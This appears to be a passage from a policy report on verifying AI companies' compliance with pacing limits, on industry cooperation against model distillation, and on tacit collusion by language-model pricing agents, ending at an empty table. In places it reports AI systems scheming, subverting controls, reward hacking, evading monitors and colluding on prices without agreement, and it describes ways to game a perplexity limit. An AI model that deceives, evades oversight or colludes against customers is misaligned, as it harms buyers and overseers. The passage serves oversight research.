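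A rival therefore has to trust METR's judgement on ambiguous evidence. Suppose the companies had agreed not to improve their models at more than 1.5 times the old pace. METR's best estimate for Anthropic was about twice the old pace, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times. Because the limit falls between those figures, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have used the estimate to prove whether Anthropic had complied.

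OpenAI has given its evaluators less access. In September, Altman promised "employee level" access, but the programme OpenAI announced on 16 November appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The programme has four assessors, each covering its own subject.

The research group Transluce published the terms of its access to OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can also use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant their requests for further access, but Transluce can report each refusal. Transluce says the arrangement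 is not comparable to employee-like access.

Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models a company could use to gain a lead unnoticed. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's management but is neither a rival nor a public authority.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, including whether training rewards models for subverting controls and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask Apollo to remove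 a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined.

By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* had reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite answer. The right to explain such limits is valuable here because, without it, the public might have read an inconclusive report as reassurance.

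METR's work at OpenAI concerns the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can sample versions of the model from different points in the run and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

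OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes four assessments of alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None of them covers how fast OpenAI is improving its models, so they could reveal a dangerous model but would not show whether OpenAI was keeping a promise to slow down.

### The comparison with bank examiners

In his September essay, Amodei cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, since regulators' staff sometimes work alongside a bank's own. Embedded evaluators work in a similar way but have very different powers. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its managers, whereas METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation.

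Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

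In August METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it does not need Anthropic's money. Future evaluators may be less independent. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

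Legal powers are not enough either. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. Its supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them.

METR can warn the public, whereas American law keeps bank examiners' reports on individual banks confidential. But unlike an examiner, who can compel a bank to change, METR cannot compel Anthropic to do anything. A public warning may be enough for AI companies to restrain one another if the other companies are willing to act on it, but none has said what it would do.

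### Perplexity as a common yardstick

A score that every company calculated in the same way would leave less to an evaluator's judgement. The leading candidate is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose it gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so its average loss is

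(ln 2 + ln 4 + ln 8) / 3 = 1.39.

Perplexity is e^1.39, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5. Researchers usually report the loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared metric. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. Other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. He also published OpenAI's own perplexity figures. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main ones: a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5,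 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

These differences are larger than they look. If the figures are natural logarithms per token, a model at 0.76 assigns a typical 100-token passage about ten billion times the probability that a model at 0.99 does.

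Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits on AI models, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning. Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November uses the same measure. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should begin.

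On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out what models learn from reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and limiting it would push them towards reinforcement learning.

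### Whose test, and which tokens

Nobody can yet tell from the two curves which company is ahead. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

Losses per token are hard to compare partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company's software divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 130, the first reports a loss of 1.00 per token and the second 0.77. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put its models closer to any fixed limit. A company could stay clear of the limit by switching to longer tokens.

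*The weighted perplexity benchmark* corrects for this by multiplying each model's loss per token by its number of tokens, which gives the total loss on the passage, and then dividing by the same number of tokens for every model. Both models in the example then score 1.00. *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) shows that the length of the text also matters, so companies would have to hold that constant too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create one shared test for all the leading companies. The test would have to stay secret, because a model that had trained on the text would predict it unusually well.

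Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that immediately, but a subtler version might pass. If one token in a thousand contained a Z and the model gave each of those a loss of 100, its average loss would rise by about 0.1. A model at 0.70 would then appear to be at 0.80, and so to comply with a rule against going below 0.75. To catch this, auditors would need to read the company's training code and data, so a shared score still depends on people with access to the company's secrets.

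### Progress that the score misses

Kaplan's figures show how much a model can improve with almost no change in loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces them alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark scale that METR also used.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
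| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 likewise had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit of 0.90 agreed between companies would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Such a limit would have had little effect for years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, so a limit might restrain companies more now than it would have in 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it had little test data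 the models had not already seen.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity by comparing open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, because companies under a cap would put more effort into whatever it didn't restrict.

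Kaplan also objects to that shift on safety grounds, because reinforcement learning rewards results, and a model can learn to get the reward without doing what its developers wanted. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes Kaplan's further warning that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues worry that a rival could steal those unused discoveries, or that a company that later broke the limit could use them all at once and reach nearly the capability it would have had without the limit. They also find it plausible that further training alone could turn current pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

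They still support a perplexity limit as a start that companies could improve on, provided a reasonable third party decides who has complied. Anthropic would rather track a combination of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That would cover much more of the danger, but using several measures gives a company near the limit more grounds to dispute that it has reached it. On its own, a perplexity limit would mostly change how companies make their models more capable, but it seems worth having if evaluators also watch reinforcement learning, as METR is about to do at OpenAI.

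### Chips that count or limit computation

Chips are harder to hide than ideas because they are physical objects. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a small second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would monitor what the chip does and could use a secret cryptographic key to sign a statement about it, for example that a training run used fewer than 10^26 operations, without revealing the model or its training data. The design would be open source, so anyone could inspect it.

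The same processor could enforce a limit by stopping any run that reached it. For example, 10,000 chips that each average 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 290 days to reach a limit of 10^26 operations. The owners and their rivals could later agree on new rules and send them to the chips as a signed update.

Whoever can sign updates controls the rules. With a mutual veto, both sides, say the United States and China, must sign each update, so neither can loosen the limit alone or tighten it on the other. If they disagree and the old rules continue, both sides keep what they had agreed to. If the chips instead stop working unless both sides renew their permission, each side can shut down the other's data centres by withholding permission. With three or more parties, a majority rule would let two of them combine against another, as A and C did against B in the earlier example. A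 unanimity rule prevents that but lets any one party block an urgent change.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also consider rules that preserve a balance of power. One such rule might bar any country from using more than 1.2 times as much computing power for AI research as its nearest rival. If one country had 100 units and the other 60, the larger could use only 72 of its units for research and would have to put the rest to other uses. Their game-theoretic analysis suggests that a comprehensive agreement of this kind could be stable, given assumptions they consider reasonable about what states want and how much states fear catastrophe.

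Equal computing power would not guarantee equally capable AI. When research runs at twice its normal pace, a six-month lead in methods could be equivalent to having six times as much computing power. It would also be hard for the device to distinguish research from ordinary business, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, as it does when serving customers.

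Chip-based checks are much less mature than evaluators or scores. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe a system that has yet to be built, and call it technically challenging. Some of the parts exist. For instance, Nvidia's H100 chip can prove to a distant user that it is genuine and running in a protected mode. But in October 2025 a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail that undermined this kind of proof. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they tapped a server's memory and extracted secret keys. Such protections mainly guard against software and remote attackers, but a chip that enforces a treaty has to resist its own owner, which may be a government with a laboratory and years to work on an attack.

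An agreement would also have to account for existing chips, which lack the device. If the world's computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the device, chips without it would still provide a quarter of that power after two years.

### How proof of compliance can help a rival

Evidence that a company is keeping to a limit may also help competitors beat the company. Anthropic gave this as its reason for redacting METR's evidence, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. A competitor that learns it is behind may race.

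States have faced the same problem with weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often fail to agree on limits because inspections good enough to prove compliance would also expose them to attack. Iraq in the 1990s shows why a government might fear this. The United States and Britain began bombing Iraq within a day of the United Nations weapons inspectors' departure in December 1998, and newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. An inspector who confirmed that a country had no hidden AI chips would also learn where its data centres were and what powered them, which would help anyone planning sabotage.

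Companies can lose less by showing their research to a trusted intermediary than by showing it to each other. Suppose a mutual limit is worth 10 to each of two companies, but each would lose 12 by showing its research to its rival, so they will not agree. If they show it to an evaluator instead, and there is a 10% chance that the secrets leak, each company's expected loss falls to 1.2 and the agreement is worth having.

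METR has already worked in roughly this way. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about its pace of progress. METR wrote each company a private report, then published one report on all of them after the companies approved what it could disclose, so no company had to show its secrets to another.

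An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is a target. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Chips could one day reduce this danger by producing signed statements that a company has complied, which would contain much less worth stealing than a researcher's notes.

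### What citizens would be able to see

The methods that work best for companies checking their rivals tend to show the public less. A device that reports only that a rival has complied would be ideal for two governments that distrust each other, but their citizens would learn nothing about what either government was using its AI for. Embedded evaluators tell the public more. Without METR, people outside Anthropic would have had only the company's own account of how much AI was speeding up its research. But they still have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

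These tools all measure AI systems and the computing power behind them, not what the systems' owners do to outsiders. A company's models could pass every test of capability and alignment while the company overcharged customers or helped a government watch its citizens. If a loyal and well-behaved model carried out the surveillance, Transluce would find no deception to report.

Rivals can use an independent checker against the public. In 2009 the European Commission fined AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, for its part in a cartel among makers of heat stabilisers for plastics. AC-Treuhand had organised the producers' meetings, collected and supplied their sales figures, and offered to mediate when they quarrelled. An evaluator that policed a limit on AI development would do similar work, though possibly for a much better purpose. Outsiders could judge that purpose only if they knew what the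 limit covered and who could change it.

Legislators could go further than the companies have offered to. They could require that a public regulator receive the full reports, widen the evaluators' task to include how companies and governments use their most capable internal models, and stop a company from restricting the access of the evaluator assessing it. The regulator would have to keep some of what it learned secret, as bank supervisors do, but it would answer to voters, unlike the committee that will receive Transluce's full findings, which answers to a foundation.

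## Joint action by leading AI firms against outsiders

By December 2026 the leading American AI companies had not agreed on any limit to their own research, but since the spring they had been working together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models. They evidently found it easier to cooperate against outsiders than to restrain one another.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They object when competitors distil those models, and their terms of service forbid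 customers from using a model's outputs to build a rival.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. It later complained about "appropriating and repackaging American innovation", as quoted in a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

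| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it tried to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic says it traced the traffic through internet addresses and account data, and that other companies had seen the same actors in some cases. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Fortune reported the same totals, but they come from Anthropic's own records, which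 outsiders cannot check.

Copying costs far less than original research. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens and the price was $15 per million tokens, 16 million exchanges would cost $480,000.

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends in significant part on copying. Its figures support this better for MiniMax than for DeepSeek, which accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. At 2,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's exchanges would total 300 million tokens, while it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion. But a small set of well-chosen examples can matter a great deal in the later stages of training, so DeepSeek could still have benefited substantially from copying. Anthropic also uses the argument to defend American export controls on chips, which hold back the same competitors.

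### Sharing information about copiers

On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but Anthropic had said in February that it was giving technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. According to Claw Times, a small news site, OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google and Anthropic declined to comment. The Fudan commentary notes that the companies set up the Forum to advance safety research.

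This cooperation needs almost no enforcement because each company gains by blocking copies of its own model, whatever the others do, and loses little by passing on a warning. The September pledge, by contrast, would have needed penalties to keep companies from breaking it.

Sharing data about attackers is also much less suspect than sharing prices. In 2014 the American antitrust authorities said that companies could exchange technical information about cyber threats. The danger to outsiders would grow if the companies shared lists of customers to refuse. Suppose each of three companies wrongly flags 1% of honest researchers, and their mistakes are independent. If each company acts alone, about 3% of researchers lose access to at least one company's models, but only one in a million loses access to all three. If all three act on a shared list, the whole 3% lose access to all three companies'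 models. Anthropic has already tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, because copiers most often exploit the programmes meant for these groups.

Joint action against model copying may also cost customers money. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all released open-weight models, which limit what American companies can charge. Part of the revenue that American AI companies lose to distillation is money that customers save. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* cites an American government estimate that puts the total loss at billions of dollars a year.

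The safety case against copying is that copies probably lack the original model's safeguards. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with biological weapons or malicious hacking, and a copier has no need to reproduce the refusals. A government could use a copy for surveillance or cyberattacks, and if the copier publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. Much of this also applies to any capable open-weight model trained without copying, because users can strip its safeguards. The argument is strongest for hacking, since the copiers mostly wanted coding ability. DeepSeek also had Claude write inoffensive answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer users away from those subjects. Anthropic has good reason to block that use, and blocking it would protect Chinese citizens as well as Anthropic's business.

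### Raising rivals' costs

Companies can also hold back smaller competitors through rules that apply to everyone. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a large firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it hurts competitors more. Unlike in a price war, the firm does not have to sell at a loss first.

Suppose a testing rule costs every AI developer $50 million a year. For a leader that sells a billion monthly subscriptions a year, the rule adds 5 cents to the cost of each. For a small developer that sells 5 million, it adds $10, and that developer may have to close. If the leader can then charge 10 cents more a month without losing customers, it takes in an extra $100 million and ends up $50 million ahead. In general, the leader gains if its price rises by more than its cost per sale does.

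In the 1965 Supreme Court case *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, a small coal company accused large mine operators of agreeing with the miners' union to impose high wages on the whole industry. The large mines used more machinery and fewer miners, so higher wages hurt them less. Rules can also put smaller firms at a disadvantage without any collusion. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that in the week after the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. They tended to keep the largest suppliers, and concentration in that market rose by 17%.

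Leaders of AI companies have asked for rules that could work against outsiders. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license developers of the most capable models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that a qualified third party test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

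Most small competitors would fall below a computing threshold, which weakens the charge that Amodei wants to burden them. Anthropic also backed California's SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both rules would cost Anthropic far more than they would cost a start-up.

Testing rules could still hurt a company trying to join the leaders. If testing delayed a new model by six months, an established company could keep selling its previous one. A newcomer that spent $50 million a month and had nothing else to sell would lose $300 million. Amodei's proposal would let the government stop companies from deploying a dangerous model, but it is less clear whether it would also stop them from using the model internally for research. If not, the leaders could widen their lead with a model too dangerous to sell.

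### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's essay on pacing, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Under its main terms, as reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company would put strong internal controls in place, have an independent auditor check whether they worked, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The controls have to monitor what models can do and keep the models from hacking other systems.

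Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it. He also said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but the published terms do not provide for that. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company's auditor reports to that company's board, so OpenAI would learn nothing about Anthropic from the audits and would have no agreed penalty to impose if it did.

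The accord is too weak to work as a cartel. It does not limit what companies build or charge, and they were already taking some of its steps. It also puts no duties on outsiders, though it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If that happened, six of the richest companies in the industry would have drafted the rules for everyone else. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, reports that critics already called the accord a moat, and argues that a 40-person laboratory could not afford the audits. Congress could easily fix this by exempting small developers, as California did.

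Nvidia's signature on the accord could matter more than it seems to, because nearly every AI developer outside China wants its chips. If Nvidia sold only to companies that met the accord's standards, outsiders would have to meet them to buy its chips, even without a law. The published terms contain no such condition. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the White House that developers were "moving together as one", and customers have reason to worry when competitors and their main supplier act together.

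Six days earlier, 26 state and territorial attorneys general had asked Congress to regulate AI. Their demands included "safeguards against anticompetitive behavior", according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026). Chen describes this as asking Congress not to shield the leading companies from competition, but competition was probably a minor concern. The summary in *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) does not mention it, and most of the letter is about escaped AI agents. The signatories wanted stricter federal oversight of the leading companies, with people "unburdened by profit maximization" in charge of that oversight (ABC News, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks*, 2026).

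The attorneys general also asked Congress to leave state AI laws in force and let state officials enforce federal ones. These measures would help outsiders more than a general warning about competition, because state officials who answer to voters could act even if the companies had won over the White House.

### A coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposes a much larger alliance, an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, secure its own supplies, and delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and would offer to share AI's benefits with other countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy.

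The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that the entente is a race nobody can win, because no one knows how to control superintelligence and the first country to build it would lose control of it. China's leaders do not want to lose control either. Tegmark therefore thinks the United States and China would each have reason to ban AI they cannot control, then press other countries to do the same, while both continued to develop safer, more limited tools.

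The main reply to Tegmark is that a lead gives the leaders time. Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that democracies could build AI more carefully if they held back authoritarian countries for a few years. This answers Tegmark only if the leaders use that time for safety, and a company will not do so if it expects another member of the coalition to overtake it. The entente therefore depends on the leading companies restraining one another first.

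Even if the coalition worked, countries outside it would be in a weak position. India or Brazil would have to accept its terms or go without its best AI, and they would depend on its goodwill once it had military superiority. Citizens of the democracies could vote, but a government that could dominate foreign states would probably have little to fear from its own public. The coalition's supporters can fairly answer that an authoritarian government with the same lead would be worse. Whether outsiders gain from the coalition depends on what would happen without it.

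### Evidence against a general cartel

The leading companies fight too much to look like a general cartel. In August 2025 Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued OpenAI and Apple under antitrust law over a deal to put ChatGPT on iPhones, and a month later xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% in June 2025, and Anthropic cut the price of its top model, Opus, by two thirds that November. OpenAI also gave away the weights of two models in August 2025.

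All of that happened before the companies began to cooperate in 2026, so it is poor evidence of how hard they have competed since. Rivals can also sue one another over some things while cooperating on others. Anthropic now has a deal for computing power with SpaceX, which owns xAI, so Anthropic partly depends on a competitor that could withhold that power.

Newcomers are stronger evidence, because an agreement among the leaders cannot control prices if outsiders can enter the market. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within about two years it was competing with the leaders. Moonshot and MiniMax were little known outside China before they released open-weight models that programmers everywhere could use. The best of these models are close enough in quality to the leaders' models for many customers. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are jointly trying to stop these developers from copying the leaders'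 models. If Anthropic is right about how much they copy, blocking them would weaken the main competitive limit on American companies' prices.

### Protecting the public or the leaders

The same measure can protect the public or the leading companies, depending on its details.

| Measure | Protects the public if | Protects the leaders if |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking distillation | Companies act on evidence of fraud and let users appeal | Companies jointly refuse customers who might become competitors |
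| Testing dangerous models | Duties depend on the danger and cover internal use | Every developer pays the same cost, or the leaders choose the tests |
| Turning the accord into law | A public authority receives the audits and can act on them | The signatories write the rules and keep the results |
| Keeping a democratic lead | The coalition spends its lead on safety and shares the benefits | The coalition uses its lead to extract money or obedience |

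Open-weight models are the hardest case, since a ban on releasing a dangerous one would protect the public but also remove a cheap competitor to the leading firms. Legislators could reduce this conflict of interest by basing the limit on what a model can do, regardless of who built it or how they trained it. They could also require the leading firms to sell access to comparable abilities on equal terms, with safeguards, so that customers who lost the free model would not also face higher prices.

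## Experiments in which AI systems act for rivals

People have made the decisions so far. Amodei proposed the slowdown, and executives chose to share data about copiers. But AI holders may soon let their systems set prices, bargain and make threats for them. Researchers have set language models against one another in markets and in simulated nuclear crises. Many of the models in the markets kept prices high without any agreement, and those in the crises rarely gave way to a threat.

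### People in markets of two to five firms

Experiments with people give a baseline. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. Each player chose how much their firm produced, and total output determined the price, so firms could collude by producing less.

Economists compare the results with the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no firm could earn more by changing only its own decision. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10 to make. A monopolist would produce 45 units and charge 55. In equilibrium, two firms produce 60 in total at a price of 40, and five firms produce 75 at a price of 25. Two firms that produced only 50 in total would be colluding to some extent. When firms choose prices instead of output, economists treat the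 equilibrium price as the competitive price.

Huck and colleagues found some collusion in markets with two firms. Markets with three firms tended to produce at the equilibrium level. In markets with four or five, firms never colluded and typically produced at least the equilibrium amount.

Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran experimental markets for 1,200 rounds. Pairs of firms slowly learned to collude, but none of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and their average output stayed above the equilibrium. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes several other studies in which collusion declined as the number of firms rose, mostly among players who could not communicate. If AI agents behaved like these human players, four or five competing AI companies would be enough to protect customers.

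### Two AI sellers that cannot talk

Early economic studies of collusion by software used simple learning algorithms. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let sellers set prices by Q-learning, a method that starts with no knowledge of the market, tries different prices and keeps updating its estimate of each one's profit. Two such sellers captured about 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn over competition. Three captured 64% and four 56%. When one algorithm cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. But the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior, so few businesses could have used them.

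Language models do not need such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 priced competing products for 300 rounds. Each copy saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. It could not contact its rival, and its instructions did not mention collusion. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

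The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit. One added an instruction not to undermine profitability, and the other added a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. With the reminder, prices averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Without it, they were even higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. When asked, models without the reminder also answered that a lower price would sell more, so the reminder contained nothing new.

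Models without the reminder wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then charged about 0.04 more on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. These effects are small compared with a monopoly markup of 0.92, so concern about price wars explains only part of the result.

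The sellers also showed signs of punishing each other for price cuts. Without the reminder, a 10-cent cut by one seller was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round, and the response faded over several rounds. With the reminder, the response was about a fifth as large.

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the instructions without the reminder. After two years of progress in AI, the model still set prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, though profits rose only 43% of the way.

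AI sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), GPT models ran two firms that could both make the same two products, but each firm could make a different one more cheaply. Without communicating, each firm moved towards the product it made more cheaply and left the other to its rival. This saves on production costs, but it leaves buyers of each product with only one seller. AI companies could divide customers similarly, with one serving businesses and another serving governments.

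### Larger markets and different models

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that adding sellers eventually brought prices close to the competitive level. They used copies of DeepSeek-R1 as the sellers and told them to care about long-run profit. Two copies charged 22% more than the competitive price, three charged 36% more, four 11% and five 3%. The increase from two sellers to three is surprising, but it may partly reflect that colluding can raise prices further when there are more sellers. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, for example, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two firms and 54% above it with four.

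Some differences between the sellers also weakened collusion. When one of two DeepSeek sellers pursued only immediate profit, the increase fell from 22% to 10%. When one seller had less information about past prices, it fell to 7%. But pairing a large version of the model with a smaller one had almost no effect, because the smaller version followed the larger one's prices.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested four-firm markets with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each was its company's cheapest model, and Lee turned reasoning off or down to the minimum. Each kind of market ran 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

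| Models running the four firms | Average price | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
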